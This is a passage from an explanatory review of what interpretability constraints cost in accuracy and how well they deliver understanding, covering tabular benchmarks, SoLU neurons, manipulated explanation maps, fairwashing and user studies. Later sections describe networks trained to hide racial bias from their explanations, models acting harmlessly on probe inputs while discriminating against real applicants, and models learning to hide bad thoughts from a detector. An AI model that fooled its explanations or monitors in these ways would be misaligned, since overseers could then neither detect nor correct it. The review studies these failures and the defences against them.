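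Stricter constraints have reduced predictive power more. A network limited to a few words per newsgroup post and a model of restaurant reviews limited to user-approved concepts both made clearly worse predictions than unconstrained models. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights had a similar effect in language models.

These results show how much predictive power is lost with current methods, but they don't prove that a loss is unavoidable, because a better method might find an accurate, readable model that these methods missed. In text and images, a single word or pixel usually carries little information by itself, so limiting the number of inputs removes much of the information that a network would otherwise combine.

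### Results across many tables of data

For tabular data, large benchmarks give a broader picture than individual examples. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51, excluding the rest because they were duplicates, artificial tasks or had quality problems, among other reasons. They rate models with Elo, a system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another is expected to predict better on about 91% of datasets.

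*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new neural network for tabular data, gives ratings on a larger collection of 142 datasets. A tuned linear model is rated 873.7. The table shows the share of datasets on which the linear model should win, calculated from the rating gaps.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected wins for the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, default settings | 873.3 | 50% |
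| LightGBM, default settings | 989.8 | 34% |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,150.0 | 17% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,377.1 | 5% |

LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. TabPFN-3.5 is a newer version of the TabPFN network. A researcher who compared the linear model only with a default random forest could report that simplicity did not reduce predictive power, but a comparison with TabPFN-3.5 would show a loss on almost every dataset.

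Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. The same report measures how far each model falls behind the best one on each dataset. The average shortfall is 30.1% for the tuned linear model, 26.1% for the default random forest, and 17.4% for tuned and averaged LightGBM. The linear model and the random forest therefore aren't quite equal, even though their Elo ratings are.

The loss seems to be larger for regression, where the task is to predict a number, than for classification. The ratings imply that the linear model beats tuned and averaged LightGBM 22% of the time on classification and only 8% on regression. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found a similar difference among interpretable methods. On 137 regression datasets, linear models did clearly worse than both explainable boosting machines (additive models with a curve for each feature) and searches for short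 formulas. On 79 classification datasets, most methods had overlapping scores. This may be partly because the study scored classifiers by F1, which doesn't measure how good their probabilities are.

These results also suggest that the linear model's ratings overstate how much predictive power models generally lose by being interpretable, since people can read the curves of an additive model too. A linear model is only the simplest option, and one with hundreds of coefficients may not be easy to read.

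*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a smaller study in which Johansson and colleagues compared trees and rule lists with ensembles, which combine the predictions of many models. On 16 classification tasks from drug research, the ensembles were more accurate, but the loss in accuracy from using a readable model was limited.

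Benchmarks cannot settle Rudin's argument about repeatedly improving the data. Erickson and colleagues use each dataset unchanged and note that better features could change the ranking. TabArena also excludes datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, where estimation error is largest and a simple model has the best chance of winning.

### Which baseline measures the loss

*XNNTab* (2025), which describes an interpretable neural network for tabular data, shows how two reasonable baselines can lead to different conclusions in one experiment. The table gives the average macro-F1 over the study's seven datasets.

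| Model | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.580 |
| Single decision tree | 0.758 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.806 |
| XNNTab | 0.809 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.827 |

XNNTab performs at least as well as an ordinary network. It scores 0.019 lower than XGBoost on average and does worse on six of the seven datasets. About half of that average gap comes from a single dataset, where XNNTab scored 0.878 and XGBoost 0.942.

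The ordinary network is the right baseline for measuring how the constraint affects a neural network's predictive power. But a bank choosing a model for loan decisions can use any algorithm, so it needs to know how much predictive power it would lose by not using the best one available. A study should report both comparisons and include simple alternatives, such as the small unpenalised networks that sometimes did better than tree-regularised ones.

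A weak baseline can make an interpretability constraint look better or worse for predictive power than it is. Wu and colleagues base their claim of no lost predictive power on comparisons with other penalties, which favours the constraint. Rudin objects to the opposite mistake of comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and blaming the difference on interpretability.

Rudin also proposes that organisations introducing black boxes for high-stakes decisions should have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. Rudin and colleagues mention her stricter proposal, which would ban black boxes for such decisions unless their users prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Proving this would be very difficult, since failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists.

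### Measuring the loss fairly

A fair comparison gives both models the same amount of tuning. TabArena tests most models with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, then chooses among these settings by eight-fold cross-validation. Using a single held-out set instead made all the models look much worse than they were, and it favoured those that already average several copies of themselves. Differences between runs matter too, because the spread Krishna and colleagues found between random starting points is larger than many of the reported losses in predictive power from making models interpretable.

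Averaging complicates comparisons because it can make a readable model unreadable. CatBoost, another ensemble of trees, led TabArena's ranking when each model used its single best settings, but three other models overtook it once the researchers averaged several tuned versions of each. TabArena also averages eight copies of most models by default, so its rating for a decision tree may overstate the performance of the single tree a doctor would read. The fair comparison is between the best black box, averaged or not, and one readable model.

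The comparison should cover the whole accuracy-complexity frontier instead of a single penalty strength, and it should not use the test cases to choose a point on that frontier. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which selects the settings in an inner round and measures performance in an outer round on cases the inner round did not use.

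The same paper warns that complexity counts aren't equivalent across types of model. A rule with two conditions has one coefficient, while an explainable boosting machine may need many table entries to represent one smooth curve. Ten rules and ten table entries are therefore not equally hard to read, so a frontier is most informative within one type of model.

A constraint that lowers accuracy on one test set can raise it on data from changed conditions. Rudin cites a network that made its diagnosis using the word "portable" on X-ray images, a label for the type of machine. Stopping the network from using the word will lower its measured accuracy on test images from the same hospital, but may raise it on images from a hospital with different machines. Accuracy rose in this way when masks made networks ignore the grey squares in Decoy MNIST.

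*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests some changes of this kind. For classification, it alters the share of positive cases in the test data by up to a factor of two. For regression, it leaves a quarter of the outcome range out of the training data and tests the models on that quarter. These tests change the mix of outcomes but not the meaning of the features, so they would probably not expose a network that relied on the word "portable".

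Computation should be reported separately from accuracy, because a constraint can make training much harder without reducing accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example with formulas of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a formula and return it in this short form. An efficient algorithm can, however, learn an equivalent but longer formula that joins many small clauses with "and". With 20 yes-or-no features, there are up to 64,000 possible clauses. Since the long formula can make the same predictions, requiring the short one makes training harder but doesn't reduce accuracy. The short form also needs less data, because there are fewer formulas to choose from.

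*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods which explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train, and it calls this extra time an "interpretability tax". Rudin adds that experts have to build meaningful features and decide what counts as interpretable. She considers this work worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model can cost more than an analyst's time.

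The last table gives one figure for each family of methods. The figures are based on different data, measures and baselines, so readers can't use them to rank the families.

| Method | Study | Kind of cost | Baseline | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Gao and colleagues | Computation | Dense models of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times as much |
| Input-gradient penalty | Ross and colleagues | Accuracy on text | Same network, no penalty | AUC 0.820 instead of 0.900 |
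| Tree regularisation | Wu and colleagues | Accuracy on speech | Same network, no penalty | AUC 0.900 instead of 0.962, with paths of 28 questions instead of 69 |
| Bayesian rule lists | Letham and colleagues | Accuracy on stroke risk | Random forest | AUC 0.756 instead of 0.774 |
| Logic rules taught to a network | Krishna and colleagues | No loss of accuracy, but the network stays unreadable | Same network, no rule | 88.0% right instead of 87.7% |
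| Rule lists learned by gradient descent | *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* | Accuracy on tables | Random forest | Macro-F1 65.8 instead of 77.8 |
| Annotation masks with a slope penalty | Zhang and colleagues | Training speed, plus people's time to draw masks | Same network, no penalty | 2.6 training steps per second instead of 12.1 |
| Response times | Lage and colleagues | People's time | No unconstrained model tested | About $1,000 for one run with crowdworkers |
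| Concepts approved by a user | Lage and Doshi-Velez | Accuracy on restaurant reviews | Random forest | 78.0% right instead of 93.5% |

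## When the penalty is met but the model is not understood

Giving up predictive power makes sense only if people then understand the model better. Training lowers the quantity that the penalty measures, but the objective does not ensure that understanding improves too. Suppose a network's complexity has a part M that the penalty measures and a part U that it misses, and training minimises loss + λM. If one network has M = 10 and U = 2, and another with the same loss has M = 4 and U = 11, training favours the second, although its total complexity is higher (15 rather than 12).

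A proxy can therefore be good for comparing ordinary models but stop working once training minimises it. M and U may rise and fall together in ordinary models, but a penalty on M favours the unusual networks in which they don't. Wu and colleagues' hybrid model had this problem because its short path length did not cover the hidden Markov model.

### Features hidden in small activations

Many neurons in ordinary language models respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. For the inputs x of a whole layer, their version is

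SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the inputs into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest inputs most of the total. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first neuron's output is about 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each output is only 0.25. A signal concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over several becomes much weaker. This favours networks that give each feature its own neuron. The pressure comes from the network's structure, so there is no penalty strength to set.

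On its own, the new function reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the loss by adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. The model then performed as well as an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. But LayerNorm also undoes some of the weakening. It turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so a signal that SoLU has made ten times smaller can return to full strength.

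Members of the team spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% in the ordinary versions. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42%, compared with 33% in the ordinary version. The team tested 60 neurons from each model, so that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

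The evaluators looked at activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the network uses the activations after it. One researcher therefore sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what we would expect if other features were passing through in small activations.

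Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at the SoLU activations could falsely believe they understood all the features. The hidden features may even be harder to study than in an ordinary model. The team still considered SoLU an improvement because it made many neurons understandable in the first MLP layer, where earlier attempts had made little progress. In a note added later, they say they have become more pessimistic about their measure because strong activations turned out to be a poor guide to a neuron's other activations, at least once researchers try to make the strong ones interpretable.

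The number of edges in a circuit is also an incomplete measure of interpretability, and Gao and colleagues write that compact circuits for particular tasks do not fully capture what people mean by the term. In their sparse models, some nodes still contribute to several concepts, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Other nodes carry information in how strongly they activate, so knowing when such a node is active isn't enough to explain it. In the bracket-counting circuit, for instance, an edge from the channel that tracks nesting depth counts the same as an edge from a simple on-off signal, though it takes more explaining. The researchers suggest using what they learned from examining circuits by hand to develop a better measure.

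### Explanations that change while predictions stay the same

A network can satisfy a penalty on its explanations while making its predictions much as before. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced such networks by continuing to train three image classifiers with the usual loss plus λ times a penalty on their heat maps. One version of the penalty was lowest when the map highlighted the picture's border, whatever the picture showed. The table gives accuracy on the standard ImageNet validation images, and the share of 10,000 of those images for which the new map was close enough to the target to count as fooled.

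| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Images with a fooled map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

Heo and colleagues tested whether the networks had really started to use different parts of the image. They took a network they had trained to produce maps that play down the most important areas, and altered the pixels of each image in order of importance. When they took the order from the original network's map, the effect on the predictions was almost the same in both networks, so the manipulated network still relied on similar areas. When they took it from the new map, the effect was smaller than for pixels chosen at random, so the new map did not correctly show which areas the manipulated network relied on.

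Another of their examples resembles the annotation masks described earlier. A network that predicted incomes from census data gave high importance to race and sex. The team trained it to show no importance for these two features. Its accuracy stayed essentially the same, but its explanation no longer revealed the bias. An expert who marks race and sex as inputs to ignore would use nearly the same objective in good faith. A network can score well on this objective whether it has stopped using race or has only changed its explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem without any attempt to deceive, when their corrected network's explanations changed more than its behaviour.

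*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is possible. Real data vary in only a few of the mathematically possible directions. Training determines how a model's output changes along those few directions, but many explanations also depend on how it changes along the others.

They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants using a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. Suppose the bank also records the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40% of income. The quantity 0.4 · income − tax is then zero for everyone, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing any decision. With a large multiple, the weights on income and tax become huge, and gender looks unimportant by comparison.

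Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the explanation that points in directions in which the data never vary. In the bank's case, this gives 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, whatever multiple the bank added. For images, the method first requires estimating the directions in which the data do vary. That took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and they expect it to be difficult and require a lot of computation for ImageNet.

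Another defence is to average the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Heo and colleagues could manipulate the resulting map convincingly only by giving up around 10% of top-5 accuracy (how often the right answer is among the network's five best guesses). Comparing two kinds of map is a less reliable defence. The manipulation in the table hardly affected one other kind of map in any of the three networks, but in DenseNet-121 it also worked on gradient maps for 92% of images.

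A person can also manipulate an explanation without changing the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes tiny changes to an image that leave the prediction almost the same but greatly alter the explanation map. This happens because the slopes of a ReLU network jump from one small region of inputs to the next. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes training networks to have small second derivatives, so that their slopes change more gradually. For methods that explain a model by querying it with altered inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using only realistic inputs. Otherwise, a model can discriminate against real applicants but behave harmlessly on the artificial cases used to explain it.

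### Simple models and their users

People may not make better decisions with a model even when it is simple and they can see exactly how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of this. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The first three experiments varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its coefficients. The fourth used only the two-feature model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the models gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

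As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. This is simulatability, the property that tree regularisation aims to improve. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where its predictions were more accurate than the participants' final estimates. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the simple, visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment didn't replicate this difference.

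The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The main surprise was that people who could see the model's coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The later experiments tested possible reasons.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the coefficients on correcting large errors |
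|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Less correction on the more unusual of two apartments |
| 2 | 750 | Prices lowered to typical American levels | The same |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

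One explanation is that people who could simulate the model well had already written down its inflated price, which then influenced their own estimate. That can't be the whole reason, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which had no guessing step. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients also distracted people from the apartment. The results with the warning fit this explanation. So does a later analysis of the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight coefficients were worst at simulating the model and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

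Studies that found a benefit mostly measured something other than decisions. Lage and colleagues selected trees that people could follow faster, and a specialist used Wu and colleagues' trees to spot strange predictions about sepsis patients. In Ross's small pilot, people found a network's mistakes more reasonable when it had been trained with a gradient penalty. Transparency also helped the researchers in the apartment study, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model valued bathrooms too highly. Someone with time to look for a model's weaknesses can therefore benefit from the same transparency that makes an ordinary user less alert. But the apartment study's participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so the results may not apply to doctors with a rule list.

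### The argument over training on interpretability signals

Since early 2026, researchers have been arguing about whether to train large models on what interpretability tools find inside them. The company Goodfire argues that they should in an essay on what it calls intentional design. The essay compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, such as a heater that runs for a fixed time whatever the temperature. Developers choose the data and the objective but cannot steer the model while it learns. With closed-loop control, they would use interpretability to see what the model is learning and correct it during training.

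The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast episode with two Goodfire researchers, presents an early method that reduces hallucinations (false statements that a language model generates as if they were fact). The method combines reinforcement learning with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The episode's page describes the broader aim as shaping what models learn and how they generalise. It also mentions that Goodfire announced this research along with a $150 million fundraising round, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

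The objection to training on an interpretability signal is that the signal stops being an independent check. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability*, from February 2026, repeats a common warning that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually makes it worse. In the standard example, developers penalise the bad thoughts a detector finds, and the model learns to have them in a form the detector misses.

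The post also notes that Goodfire's approach differs by splitting the gradient into meaningful components and applying only some of them. For example, one component might make a model's answers more accurate and another might make them more flattering. Leaving out a component doesn't directly reward weights that lower the detector's reading, as a penalty does. But the split may be imperfect, and training could still teach the unwanted behaviour through the remaining components. The post's author doesn't know whether the difference is enough.

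In a comment on *goodfire and training on interpretability*, Steven Byrnes says he thinks that connecting interpretability outputs to a reward function in the right way could make some AI algorithms safer. He offers human compassion as an analogy and takes no position on Goodfire or on language models.

Recent experiments give both sides some support. Zhang and colleagues' activation penalty largely stopped networks from relying on the tags in chest X-rays, while some of Singh and colleagues' designs raised their interpretability score by printing answers to the test questions. In both cases, the researchers could tell what had happened only because they had a test that was not used in training. This suggests that the danger depends more on whether researchers keep another good measure out of the loss than on whether they include a given signal in it.

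### Checks that stay outside the training

The simplest check is to penalise one measure and report another. For example, a network trained for short path lengths could be judged by how well people predict its answers. The second measure has to capture something different, because the simplest model by one proxy may not be the simplest by another. For SoLU, this measure would have to include weak activations and activations after LayerNorm. Researchers could also set the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. If they get much worse, the interpretable strong activations account for only part of what the model does.

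A measure also stops being an independent check if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 networks are equally understandable, and the measure has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring network will score about 9 points above the average by luck alone. The developers should therefore choose the network first and then run the final check on new cases.

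To check for manipulated or misleading explanations, researchers should change something the explanation says is important and observe the prediction. Heo and colleagues' pixel-altering test works even without the original network, because an inspector can compare altering pixels in the order ranked by the displayed map with altering them in a random order. Large but realistic changes to an input are better than tiny ones, since a function's slope can be close to zero where it has levelled off. They are also better than blanking out pixels, which creates images unlike any in the training data. Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit by using it to predict new failures and looking for them in the complete model, as Gao and colleagues did with long nested lists.

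Neither of these checks would have revealed the problem with the apartment model, whose coefficients described exactly how it worked. Finding such a problem requires a test in which the model's intended users do the task they will use it for. The test should include cases in which the model is badly wrong, and a group that works without the model. In the first apartment experiment, the group without the model gave better estimates than the groups that had it for a real apartment that the model overpriced.

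Such a test can also compare ways of presenting the same model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the coefficients until they ask for them. Payments to participants in all four experiments totaled about $7,300. Doctors or loan officers would cost more to recruit, but developers need to test only the finished model, not every step of its training.
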